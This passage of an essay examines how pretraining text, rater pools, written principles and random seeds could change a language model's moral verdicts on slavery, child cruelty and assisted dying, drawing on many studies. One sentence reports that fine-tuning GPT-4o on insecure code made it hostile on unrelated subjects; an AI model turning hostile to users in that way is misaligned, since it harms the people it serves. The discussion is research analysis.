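These are near alternatives, since a developer could have made each choice differently for the same purpose. Neither Kocur nor Liu tested whether they would change a moral verdict. In a modern corpus, a filter against hateful language is the most likely to change one. It would remove old defences of slavery, and perhaps also some abolitionist writing that quotes slaveholders at length. Since modern writers overwhelmingly condemn slavery, either loss should make little difference to the verdict on slavery.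 A filter that removed discussions of suicide for safety reasons might remove more writing from one side of the assisted dying debate than from the other, and its designers might never notice.

### A different mix of languages and countries

Developers choose training languages for commercial reasons, but the proportions depend heavily on what text happens to be online and easy to collect. A moderately different mix is therefore a fairly close possibility, while a corpus drawn mainly from another culture is a remote one for most companies.

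Swedes and Indonesians disagree so sharply about abortion that training a model on a larger share of Indonesian text might well change its verdict. The verdict need not move as far as the typical Indonesian view, because published writing in every country over-represents educated people and institutions, whose views can differ from those of the rest of the population. The period corpora are extreme examples. TypewriterLM's text comes mostly from American and British books, with nothing from India or other English-speaking countries, and Liu's is weighted towards official histories, commentaries and the Buddhist and Daoist canons.

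The Polish, Chinese and English models differ in size, training cutoff and genre of text as well as language, so comparing them can't settle how much language matters. A fair test would use models with the same architecture and amount of training, vary only the share of training text from each country, and ask every model the same moral questions in the same language.

### A later collection date

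Liu used that kind of design for dates, training three models of 294 million parameters each. The first was trained on text up to 1644, the second on text up to 1840, and the third on the 1840 corpus plus court records and other books from later in the century. The additions made up only 2.7% of the text. On histories of events before the 1820s, the second and third models predicted the text about equally well, within 2% of each other in every decade. From the 1820s, where the added records begin, the third model was clearly better, by a margin that grew to between 10% and 20% from the 1840s on.

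So a small addition changed what the model knew about the period the addition covered, and little else. If values behaved the same way, a corpus collected a year later would change a model's views only on questions people had started arguing about that year. Opinion on long-standing questions moves slowly. American support for euthanasia, for example, rose by less than half a percentage point a year on average between 1947 and 2024. Collecting the corpus a year or two later is a very near alternative, but by this reasoning it would be fairly harmless.

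The comparison with values may not hold, though. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it hostile on unrelated subjects, so narrow additions to the training text can have wide moral effects, at least when they come late in training. The effects of earlier changes may fade before training ends, as the compassionate values in *Helpfulness Hurts* partly did.

Yakura and colleagues propose a more ambitious experiment. Researchers would continue training a 1930 model towards 1950 in two versions, one trained on a record that includes the Second World War and one on a record with the war removed. They could then see which of the model's convictions depended on the war. However, nobody could check the second version against history, and researchers would have to invent its text, because nearly everything written in those years refers to the war.

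Small versions of such experiments take little computing time or money. Each of Liu's 294-million-parameter models took about four hours on one graphics processor, and Kocur spent about $104 on all three Polish models. But models this small may be too weak to give moral answers worth measuring.

### What would change the three test beliefs

It is hard to think of a plausible corpus that would teach a model that cruelty to a child for fun is acceptable. When English, Polish and Chinese writers of past centuries defended harsh treatment, they defended it as punishment. Talkie's divided answers on hitting a misbehaving child fit this pattern and give little reason to expect it to call cruelty for fun acceptable. No researcher in these four projects asked about such cruelty, so this is a guess based on the kind of text the models were trained on.

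The two English models' training text probably included enough abolitionist writing for them to condemn slavery, since Britain and the United States had both outlawed it decades before 1913. Lüshi-1840 is the most likely of the four to excuse it, because the Qing government abolished slavery only in the last years of the dynasty, and almost all of the model's training text was written before then. To make a modern assistant excuse slavery by changing only its training text, a developer would have to leave out most of what people have written since the abolitionists won, and a filtering error would not remove that much. A present-day model's condemnation of slavery therefore looks safe against changes in its training text. Its verdicts on related questions are a little less secure, as Talkie's verdict on interracial marriage suggests, because a model can learn the case against slavery and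 still keep much of the racial thinking that accompanied the practice.

The verdict on assisted dying is the most sensitive to the choice of training text, especially to the mix of countries represented and to filters that remove more from one side of the argument. Either could easily have been different, which makes the belief doubtful on the available evidence, though no experiment here has shown that changing either one reverses the verdict. A developer who changed the text might not see the effect, because models sometimes avoid taking a side. GPT-5.5 did so in almost a third of its trial answers to Yakura and colleagues, and this evasiveness more likely comes from post-training than from the corpus.

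## How far model verdicts depend on raters and written principles

Two models with the same pretraining can give different verdicts on assisted dying if their developers post-train them differently. Changing the raters or the written principles can change the verdicts, though much more easily on some questions than on others.

### From a rating to a disposition

Suppose that a pretrained model's answers are evenly split on whether it is permissible to help a competent dying adult die. The developer collects pairs of these answers, one for and one against, and asks raters which answer in each pair is better. Assume that the answers differ only in their verdict, although real raters also reward clear writing and good manners.

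The developer then fits the reward model's scores to these choices. Under the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If raters choose the supporting answer 60% of the time, the best fit scores it higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The same gap would result if every rater were slightly inclined to support assisted dying, so the scores can't distinguish that case from one in which 40% of raters were firmly against it. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) describes such systems as approximating a single "ground truth" that stands for an "average" user.

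Finally, the training software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of a supporting answer by (60/40)^k, where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the model starts out evenly divided, at k = 1 it supports assisted dying in 60% of its answers, just as its raters do. At k = 10 the odds are about 58 to 1, or 98% of its answers. The table shows how different pools of raters would affect the same model.

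| Raters who prefer a given verdict | Answers giving that verdict, k = 1 | Answers giving that verdict, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 2% |
| 99% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 79% | 79% | almost 100% |

If raters' split on assisted dying changes from 60/40 to 40/60, the model's verdict reverses, although only one rater in five has a different view. But after an equal shift on slavery, from 99% of raters condemning it to 79%, a strongly trained model will still condemn it almost every time.

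Pretraining offers some protection. A model that started with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of assisted dying, and was then trained with the 40/60 pool, would still support it in about 71% of its answers at k = 5 but only about 25% at k = 10.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the paired choices themselves, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In the ideal case, this gives the same result as training with a reward model. A developer can also lose the minority view before training begins, by settling each pair with a majority vote. If every rater judges every pair, a pool split 60/40 then produces the same training data as a pool split 99/1.

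### Raters from different groups

Datasets of people's ratings, such as PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024), can show that raters disagree. To find out whether those disagreements affect a model, researchers have to train otherwise identical models on different groups' ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, using ratings from 1,095 people from the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers that a model without safety filters gave to prompts about gender. For each comparison between two groups, they trained separate copies of seven models on each group's ratings, using the same number from both.

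Ali and colleagues found that models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than models trained on men's, by about 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by about 5 points, as did training on White participants' ratings rather than Black participants'. The results were consistent across the seven models, but they concern tone more than moral verdicts, and another language model did the scoring. The study didn't train separate models on American and German ratings, so it doesn't show how the raters' country would affect a model's answers.

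The groups' ratings also overlapped heavily. People of the same sex, politics or ethnicity agreed only modestly about how toxic an answer was (0.33 to 0.44 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Replacing male raters with female raters is therefore a much smaller change than reversing a 60/40 split on a moral question.

How the developer handled disagreement among raters mattered more than who the raters were. Participants gave the same answer different ratings about 85% of the time. Training on every rating cut toxicity by about 24 points, while training on majority votes cut it by 16. Training only on answers that all the raters agreed on cut it by 4, probably in part because so few answers qualified. A five-point rating scale cut toxicity by 24 points, and a two-point scale cut it by 20. A developer could easily have made any of these choices differently without a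 moral reason.

Other evidence suggests that groups can differ in the principles behind their choices. In an experiment in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), a model derived written rules from each of two groups' choices, and GPT-4o used those rules to predict which answers people would prefer. With the first group's rules, GPT-4o correctly predicted 77% of that group's choices but only 38% of the second group's, which is worse than chance. With the second group's rules, it correctly predicted 61% of that group's choices and 50% of the first group's.

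Delphi, a model built to give moral judgments, is a more direct case of raters shaping verdicts. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), its developers trained it on 1.75 million human moral judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Many people found Delphi's answers intuitive, but because the pool of raters was so narrow, it is hard to know how many of those answers would have been the same if it had been trained on judgments from Nigeria or Indonesia, where most people condemn homosexuality or abortion.

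Older evidence suggests that post-training can make a model less like the people it learned from. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave several versions of GPT-3 a questionnaire on how much weight they placed on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The version they believed OpenAI had trained on human feedback scored further from the human groups in the study than its predecessor did. This fits the arithmetic above, in which strong training exaggerates a modest majority, but the two versions may also have differed in other ways.

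### What written principles settle

A developer can also write down the values it wants a model to have. In Constitutional AI, a method introduced by Anthropic, a model answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply, such as a question about whether morning or night is better for robbing a shop. A model then criticizes and revises the answer using a written list of principles, and the developer trains on the revised version. The method still depends on human opinion, but the few people who write the list do work that would otherwise fall to many raters.

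OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, sets some limits that no user can change, including bans on helping with genocide, torture, human trafficking, forced labour or child abuse. These rules govern conduct, so a model could in principle follow them without any view about slavery. But a model that refuses such help however the user words the request already meets much of the working test for moral belief. The bans therefore largely settle a model's verdicts on slavery and on cruelty to a child.

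Assisted dying is not on that list, so a model's response could depend on how it applies the general rules. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules of an earlier version, which include taking an objective point of view, presenting perspectives from across the range of opinion, and not encouraging self-harm. A model that classes assisted dying as a moral controversy should set out both sides, while one that classes it as self-harm may steer people away from it.

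Such gaps seem to be common. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a test of twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that each forced a choice between values. Where the models disagreed most, they violated the written specification 5 to 13 times as often. The specifications contained contradictions and ambiguous rules, and models from different families consistently favoured different values.

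OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that models often work where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". A moral realist can accept this, since people may disagree about a question that has a correct answer. The company also deliberately leaves some moral questions open because it doesn't want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". If its model follows this policy and takes no side on assisted dying, it may have no belief on the question, modally safe or unsafe.

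### Changing the text

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest experiment on written principles, in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to be helpful without regard to safety, then trained copies of it with four different sets of principles. Three sets expressed standard moral theories: consequentialism (judge acts by their outcomes), deontology (follow duties and respect persons whatever the outcome) and virtue ethics (act as a person of good character would). The fourth required the model to be subordinate to humans. The training prompts were the same for all four, so the main difference was the principles.

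Del Pinal and colleagues then presented 360 statements and asked the models whether they would say each one. One statement endorsed following moral rules even when breaking them would do less harm. The consequentialist model agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones than the other models did, and the deontological model showed the reverse pattern. The model trained on virtue ethics also agreed with the statements that matched its principles, though the original model already tended to do so. The subordinate model's results were less clear, partly because it hedged so much.

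When Del Pinal and colleagues trained models only on requests about harassment, or only on requests about illegal acts, the models still took on much of the broader moral outlook in their written principles. A model's general moral view can therefore depend on which principles its developer used, even if the developer applied them only to a narrow range of cases.

All four sets of principles nevertheless made the model refuse far more harmful requests. Before this training, more than 90% of its responses to harmful requests were unsafe. Even the least successful narrow training cut harmful responses by about 56 percentage points. So principles that give different reasons why an act is wrong can still each lead a model to refuse it. A consequentialist and a deontologist can both condemn slavery, but they are much more likely to disagree about pushing one man off a footbridge to save five.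 On the narrow reading of safety, which considers only one question at a time, the verdict on slavery looks safe against a change of principles. On a wide reading, disagreement about related questions could still count against its safety.

Developers can also put principles in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives at the start of a conversation. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested ten openly available models on medical dilemmas with three statements of principles and with none. One statement came from the American Medical Association, one from the World Health Organization (WHO), and one was a short instruction to "first, do no harm". Other models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on its attention to patient autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm.

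The texts changed scores for autonomy and justice most, and hardly changed scores for doing good, which were already close to the maximum. On clinical dilemmas, the WHO text raised Yi-1.5-34B's justice score from 1.36 to 1.70, while the "do no harm" text lowered it to 1.27. The WHO text gave eight of the ten models their best overall score on these dilemmas, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's overall score from 1.57 to 1.25.

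These scores measure which considerations an answer covers, and an answer can discuss autonomy at length and still oppose assisted dying. The instructions also leave the model's weights unchanged, so they are more like giving a doctor a hospital rulebook than a different medical education. They still matter to patients, because the same model may emphasize different considerations if another hospital writes the instructions.

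### Verdicts from different developers

Companies recruit different raters and write different principles, so comparing their models gives a rough idea of how much these differences matter. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer 2024) reports a survey of 28 models that the two ran with colleagues in May 2023. It contained about 1,400 choices, half of them with an obvious answer. When the answer was obvious, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, most models chose the same action as human judges.

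In one of the ambiguous cases, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. Most models split their answers fairly evenly on such questions, but four large commercial models that had been trained extensively on human preferences made firm, similar choices. Shi and Scherrer suggest that this training may instil strong preferences even where common sense gives no obvious answer, as happens to the evenly divided model in the worked example. The four models probably agreed either because the companies' raters leaned the same way or because the models shared some other influence.

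More recently, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, on 100 moral scenarios written by Madur, an independent researcher. Without extended reasoning, all five gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. Their agreement on the other 21 was close to chance, but it was bound to be low because those scenarios were selected because the models disagreed on them.

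Madur reports that on those 21 scenarios an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed. With five models and two possible verdicts, six pairs agree if one model differs from the other four, and four agree if the split is three to two. The average therefore implies that a single model differed from the rest in roughly 15 of the 21. Across all 100 scenarios, two models chosen at random would give opposite verdicts about 10% of the time. This figure can be used as the rate at which verdicts flip when the developer changes, but it depends heavily on how many hard cases Madur happened to write.

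Some of that 10% may come from unsettled verdicts. When Madur let the same models reason before answering, Anthropic's and Google's changed their verdicts on 1% of scenarios and Alibaba's on 9%. But some differences between models are stable. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ordered 18 dilemmas in broadly similar ways, and that a model that departed from the consensus did so consistently, however the question was asked.

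Models from different companies are also surprisingly similar. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), ten models from nine American and Chinese companies ranked acts related to different moral values. All ten placed sanctity lowest, and eight placed authority highest. Ali and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025), in which the preferences of 21 models varied much less than those of 15,000 people in five countries.

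This is reassuring only if the companies made their choices independently. Much of their pretraining text probably overlaps, and they may follow one another's methods. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI matched human moral labels about 88% to 89% of the time, but that models and people gave different reasons. Two models that agree about slavery for different reasons may disagree about a related practice, such as prison labour.

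### How easily the raters or the text could have been different

A developer that hires 40 raters could easily have hired a different 40 from the same pool. If the pool's views matched those of American adults, 71% of it would support euthanasia as Gallup describes it, and fewer than one in 500 groups of 40 would have a majority against it. If support in the pool were only 55%, about one group in five would. So on many questions, drawing different raters from the same population is unlikely to change a model's verdict, but the risk grows quickly as opinion approaches an even split.

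A child is more exposed to this kind of chance than a model is. An American parent has about a three in ten chance of opposing euthanasia. If people married without regard to each other's views, both partners would oppose it in at least 8% of couples, and the true share is probably higher because couples tend to agree. But parents have less control over the result, since many adult children disagree with them, whereas strong preference training can turn a 60% majority among raters into near unanimity in a model's verdicts. Averaging many raters protects a model from any one rater's unusual views, but it makes the model's verdicts depend heavily on which side has the majority.

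Real rater pools are not random samples, however. Ali and colleagues aimed for a balance of ages and political views, but 73% of their participants were 40 or younger and conservatives were under-represented. A developer that recruits through another website or in another country could therefore get a different majority on assisted dying without intending to. Recruiting in Indonesia instead of Sweden would almost certainly reverse the majority on abortion, but that is a more remote possibility for a company that wants an assistant for its home market.

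Written principles are quick to change, but the changes are rarely accidental. Dozens of people have contributed text to OpenAI's document, and a broad group from across the company approves each update. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 revision clarified how models should treat teenagers and handle false premises, and removed some outdated guidance. It is easy to imagine OpenAI wording the rule on self-harm differently, or adding an exception for assisted dying where it is legal, but much harder to imagine it permitting forced labour.

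They could more easily have left forced labour off the list. But the omission would probably not change the model's verdict, because the pretraining text and nearly any group of raters would still count against slavery. To produce a model that excuses slavery, a developer would have to choose the wrong text, raters and principles all at once. By contrast, the principles leave assisted dying open and the pretraining text contains both sides, so a modest change in the raters could decide which side the model takes, if it takes one.

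## How far model verdicts depend on the random seed

Changing the random seed produces a closer alternative to the actual model than any other change a developer could make to the training run, so the modal safety of a verdict depends heavily on how often a new seed reverses it.

### What a seed changes

Computers generate "random" numbers by applying a formula to a starting number, the seed, so the same seed always produces the same choices. In pretraining, the seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the text. It also determines random choices in post-training. Developers often keep the pretrained weights unchanged and train a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, and the seed sets their starting values. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and the software rewards the better ones, so the seed also affects which answers the model produces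 and learns from.

A chatbot usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities its weights assign, so one model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. This sampling randomness is easy to confuse with the effect of a training seed. Suppose two models trained from different seeds each support assisted dying in 60% of their answers. One answer from each would conflict 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though changing the seed made no difference to the rate of support. To avoid the confusion, researchers can ask each model many times and compare the shares, or use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so that any remaining differences between the models come from training.

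*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports such a comparison on a test of 1,000 questions. The choice of questions could be expected to shift a model's score by about 3.4 percentage points either way, and retraining from another seed shifted it roughly twice as much. Experiments that compare two models trained on different data therefore need to find a difference larger than the shift from changing the seed. The differences of about five points that Ali and colleagues found between groups of raters would be doubtful if they came from a single model, but they held up across seven.

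Some models hardly vary their verdicts when asked the same question again. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva put the same Reddit quarrels to models repeatedly and scored the spread of verdicts from 0 (always the same) to 1 (evenly divided among the options). GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and Claude 3.7 averaged 0.055, while DeepSeek averaged 0.157. But we can't infer from one set of weights giving steady answers how a model trained from a different seed would answer.

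### Answers the training data leave open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain how two training runs can score alike and still produce models that behave differently. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. They compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 is solved by 3 and 7, by 6 and 4, and by many other pairs, so it doesn't determine x. A network may likewise predict its training text equally well with many different settings of its weights, but its answers to questions that the text hardly covers may depend on the setting. The seed helps determine which setting the developer gets, and the usual tests can't reveal the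 difference because they use the same kind of data as training.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish variation across seeds from a flaw in the training data, which would give every run the same defect. A corpus in which nearly every writer defended slavery would presumably produce a model that excuses slavery whatever the seed. Verdicts could therefore agree across seeds and all be false.

### Repeated runs of older models

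The first repeated-run experiments used BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns to fill in missing words. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained its larger version five times, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times for particular tasks. In one task, the models rated how similar two sentences were, and their ratings matched human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then checked whether each model rated sentences about doctors and other professions as closer to sentences about men or about women. The correlation between these leanings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, the models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Their accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another, particularly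 in the pronoun task, so some of the difference came from the pretraining seed.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained a smaller BERT 25 times. Accuracy on a pronoun test was about 62.6% and varied little, but the gender correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed. They then pretrained each model further on text with "he" and "she" randomly swapped, which lowered the correlation by 0.16 on average. Changing the seed could therefore shift the correlation more than changing the text did. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) found that the seed also affected which professions a model linked to which sex, with scores for individual professions correlating at only about 0.60 between runs.

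Sellam and colleagues distinguish conclusions about a single trained model (an artifact) from conclusions about the procedure that produced it. Users of a model need the first kind, while developers planning a training run need the second.

These results are only loosely related to moral verdicts, because associating nurses with women is different from judging that men shouldn't be nurses. BERT is also tiny by current standards. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) is more relevant, since deciding whether a comment is toxic involves a value judgment. It found that classifiers with similar average accuracy often gave conflicting decisions on individual comments, and it lists the random seed among the seemingly innocuous choices that can cause these conflicts.

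*PolyPythias* (2025), a larger set of repeated pretraining runs, looks more reassuring. It covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes and concludes that training is largely stable, with some exceptions. It examined test performance, the models' internal representations and how their weights changed during training. But the BERT experiments suggest that bias can differ greatly between runs even when test performance is stable.

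### Survey opinions after repeated post-training

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, compared the effect of the seed with the effect of the data. They started from 200 Pew survey questions that most Democrats answer one way and most Republicans another, and generated 25 rewordings of each question used for training. They built eleven training sets, in which the share of Democratic answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

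They post-trained three pretrained models of seven or eight billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) in five ways. All five methods began by training the model to imitate example answers. One method used only this step, and the others added direct preference optimization, a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, or both in either order. The main measure was an agreement score, the share of answers that matched the Democrats' majority among those that matched either party's majority.

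When Llama learned only by imitation, its agreement score ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 across the eleven mixtures of opinions. To measure the seed's effect, Liu and colleagues ran all five paths with three seeds, producing 495 finished models. They repeated only post-training, so all copies of a given model shared one pretraining run. The typical standard deviation between seeds was between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and the path.

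For Llama trained by imitation, the typical difference due to the seed was 0.042. With the same training, raising the Democratic share of the data from 40% to 60% moved the model's score from 0.26 to 0.72, or about 0.023 per percentage point. Changing the seed therefore typically had about the same effect as changing two of every hundred answers in the training data. That was enough to change which way the model leaned when the data were almost evenly split, but not when one side had a clear majority.

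The post-training method also affected how much the seed mattered. Adding direct preference optimization after imitation reduced the spread on all three models. Adding GRPO instead raised it on two of them, from 0.033 to 0.064 and from 0.023 to 0.064. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO learns from the model's own sampled answers, so chance differences in those answers feed back into its weights.

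However, the agreement score is an average, so it can hide reversals on particular questions. Two runs that both score 0.72 could in principle give different parties' answers on 56% of the questions, if they never gave the Republican answer to the same question. The models' opinions may also have been shallow. When Liu and colleagues listed the answer options in reverse order, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too, which suggests that the models had partly learned which option number to pick. Many of these opinions would fail the working test for belief, so the experiment is better evidence about the relative influence of data and seed than about moral beliefs.

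### Cognitive biases after repeated fine-tuning

In an earlier study, data and seed had effects of similar size. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, examined 32 cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgment, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. They compared each model's answers to prompts with and without the element that can trigger the bias, and scored the difference from −1 to 1. A score near zero means no bias, and a negative score means a bias in the opposite direction.

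They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instruction data, Tulu-2 (mostly conversations) and Flan (more than a thousand language tasks). They fine-tuned each model on each set with three seeds, giving twelve models. Like Liu and colleagues, they did not repeat pretraining. The table shows some of the largest differences between seeds, with scores from a general-knowledge test for comparison.

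| Model and instruction data | Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | Preference for the status quo | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | General knowledge | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| T5, Flan | Overvaluing what one owns | 0.34 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
| T5, Flan | Favouring one's own group | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 |
| T5, Flan | General knowledge | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

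Most biases varied less between seeds. The published standard deviations between seeds, averaged over all 32 biases, range from 0.08 to 0.13 depending on the model and the data. In 9 of the 128 combinations of model, data and bias, one seed produced a score of at least 0.1 and another produced −0.1 or lower.

Swapping the instruction data changed the three-seed average by about 0.11 for OLMo and 0.09 for T5. Part of that change is noise, since averages of three runs with this much spread would differ by roughly 0.06 or 0.07 by chance. Swapping the pretrained model while keeping the instruction data changed the average by about 0.12.

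Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases, because models sharing a pretrained base had more similar bias patterns than models sharing instruction data. On a measure of how well the models separate into groups (maximum 1), grouping by pretrained base scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. This supports their ranking, but both scores are low. The two bases, OLMo and T5, differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text, and each came from a single pretraining run. The effect they attribute to pretraining therefore includes whatever the pretraining seed contributed.

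The two studies are easier to reconcile if seeds matter most when the training data don't settle the answer. Liu and colleagues' training sets contained answers to the questions later used to test the models, so the data had far more influence than the seed. Tulu-2 and Flan weren't designed to make a model prefer or reject the status quo, so the seed could have more influence on that preference.

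### Repeated runs and moral verdicts

There seems to be no published study that repeats the training of a leading model, or even a small one, and directly scores the moral verdicts of the resulting models. For pretraining, the main reason is cost. Each of Sellam and colleagues' 25 runs took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialized chips, for a model far smaller than any current assistant. Itzhak and colleagues say they did not repeat the pretraining of models with 7 and 11 billion parameters because of the cost. Repeating the pretraining of its best model would cost a company a great deal and produce a second model much like the first.

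Cost is a weaker reason not to repeat post-training. Itzhak and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took five to ten days on four graphics processors, which many university laboratories could afford. A laboratory could repeat such runs and ask the resulting models about slavery and assisted dying.

Comparing models from different companies provides some indirect evidence, because they differ in seed as well as in everything else. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families had markedly similar moral profiles when they chose among options representing six basic moral concerns. Madur's five models gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 scenarios. If a change of seed often reversed verdicts, separately trained models would be unlikely to agree this much. Seeds could still explain some of the disagreement on the other 21 scenarios, though differences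 in text, raters and principles probably matter more.

### The three test beliefs across seeds

Nobody appears to have tested whether a model's verdict on cruelty to a child for fun changes with the random seed, but there is good reason to expect that it doesn't. Pretraining text, raters and written principles all condemn such cruelty, so the seed should have very little effect on the verdict. The same reasoning applies to slavery. Both conclusions are inferred from experiments on other questions, and even a direct test with three seeds could miss a rare reversal.

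Attitudes related to slavery may be less secure. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, the models agreed on the main task but differed in the stereotypes they had learned. Two seeds could likewise produce models that both condemn slavery but associate some races with crime or servility to different degrees. On the narrow reading of safety, this difference would not affect whether the belief about slavery is safe. On a wide reading it could, if the associations led one of the models to a false verdict on a similar question.

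Whether the seed could reverse the verdict on assisted dying probably depends on how evenly the raters are divided. Take the strongly trained model from the earlier example (k = 10), which starts out undecided and exaggerates its raters' majority. Suppose that changing the seed has the same effect as moving the share of raters in favour by two percentage points in either direction, roughly as it did for Llama. If 60% of raters were in favour, the model would support assisted dying in 96% to 99% of its answers, so the seed would hardly matter. If raters were evenly split, the model could support it in 69% of its answers with one seed and 31% with another.

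If raters were evenly divided, the seed would work much like the pill that causes either a belief or its opposite. It is unclear how close any commercial model comes to that case, because developers seldom publish how their raters divide on such questions. A developer could measure how much the post-training seed matters by repeating post-training on the same pretrained model with different seeds and asking each resulting model about assisted dying many times.

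## Putting people and models on one scale

The evidence about people is mostly poll shares and correlations between relatives, while the evidence about models is mostly scores and percentages of answers. We can convert both into flip rates, meaning the share of comparable cases that produce the opposite verdict.

### Disagreement and error

Since 71% of Americans favour euthanasia, a supporter has a flip rate of 29% among her compatriots and an opponent has one of 71%. A single figure for the question is the chance that two randomly chosen adults disagree. The chance that the first supports euthanasia and the second doesn't is 0.71 × 0.29, and the reverse is equally likely, so they disagree 41% of the time. In general, if a share p of cases yields a verdict, two random cases disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This peaks at 50% when opinion splits evenly, and falls to about 2% when 99 people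 in 100 agree.

The rate of disagreement sets a minimum rate of error. When two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no moral question, a realist has to say that exactly one of them is wrong. So if pairs disagree with probability d, at least d/2 of all the verdicts are false. For euthanasia the minimum is about 21%. The actual error rate is higher (29% if euthanasia is permissible, 71% if it isn't), but d/2 is still a minimum when d is averaged over many questions, even if nobody knows the answers. Madur compared models from five companies and found that pairs of them disagreed on about 10% of scenarios, so at least about 5% of their verdicts were false.

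Agreement does not set a maximum error rate. If every pair agrees, d is zero whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) therefore measures consistency and validity separately. It tests consistency by reversing the order of the options in a moral choice. Its validity tests include checking whether a model's reading of a fable matches the accepted moral. Models trained to reward their own moral arguments became more decisive but also easier to sway. A flip rate near zero likewise shows that a verdict is stable, but not that it is correct.

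### How many reruns are enough

Suppose a developer retrains a model three times from new seeds, and all three copies condemn slavery as the original does. If the flip rate is f, the chance of three matches is (1 − f)³. That chance is 5% when f is 63%, so at 95% confidence the developer can't rule out a flip rate as high as 63%. The developer would need 59 matching runs to rule out a flip rate of 5%, and 299 to rule out 1%.

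Liu and colleagues used three seeds, as did the fine-tuning study of cognitive biases. Even the largest sets of repeated pretraining runs are small by this standard. If all ten seeds of a PolyPythias model gave the same moral verdict, the flip rate could still be as high as 26%, and if 25 copies of BERT agreed, it could still be as high as 11%.

Studies of people have the opposite problem. A twin registry contains thousands of pairs, enough for a precise average, but it reruns each childhood only once.

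### Turning a correlation into agreement

Twin and family studies report correlations, which we have to convert into probabilities of agreement. We assume that people's leanings on assisted dying lie on a continuous scale and follow a bell curve, and that people say yes if they are above the middle. If two relatives' leanings correlate at r, the probability that they give the same answer is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. This is 50% for r = 0, as for strangers, and 67% for r = 0.5.

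In the Virginia study of attitudes to abortion and gay rights, the views of parents and their adult children correlated at 0.37 to 0.50, and those of identical twins at 0.55 to 0.68. If opinion were evenly split, 33% to 38% of parent-child pairs and 26% to 31% of twin pairs would disagree. If it were split 71 to 29, as it is on euthanasia, 22% to 27% of twin pairs would disagree, compared with 41% of pairs of strangers.

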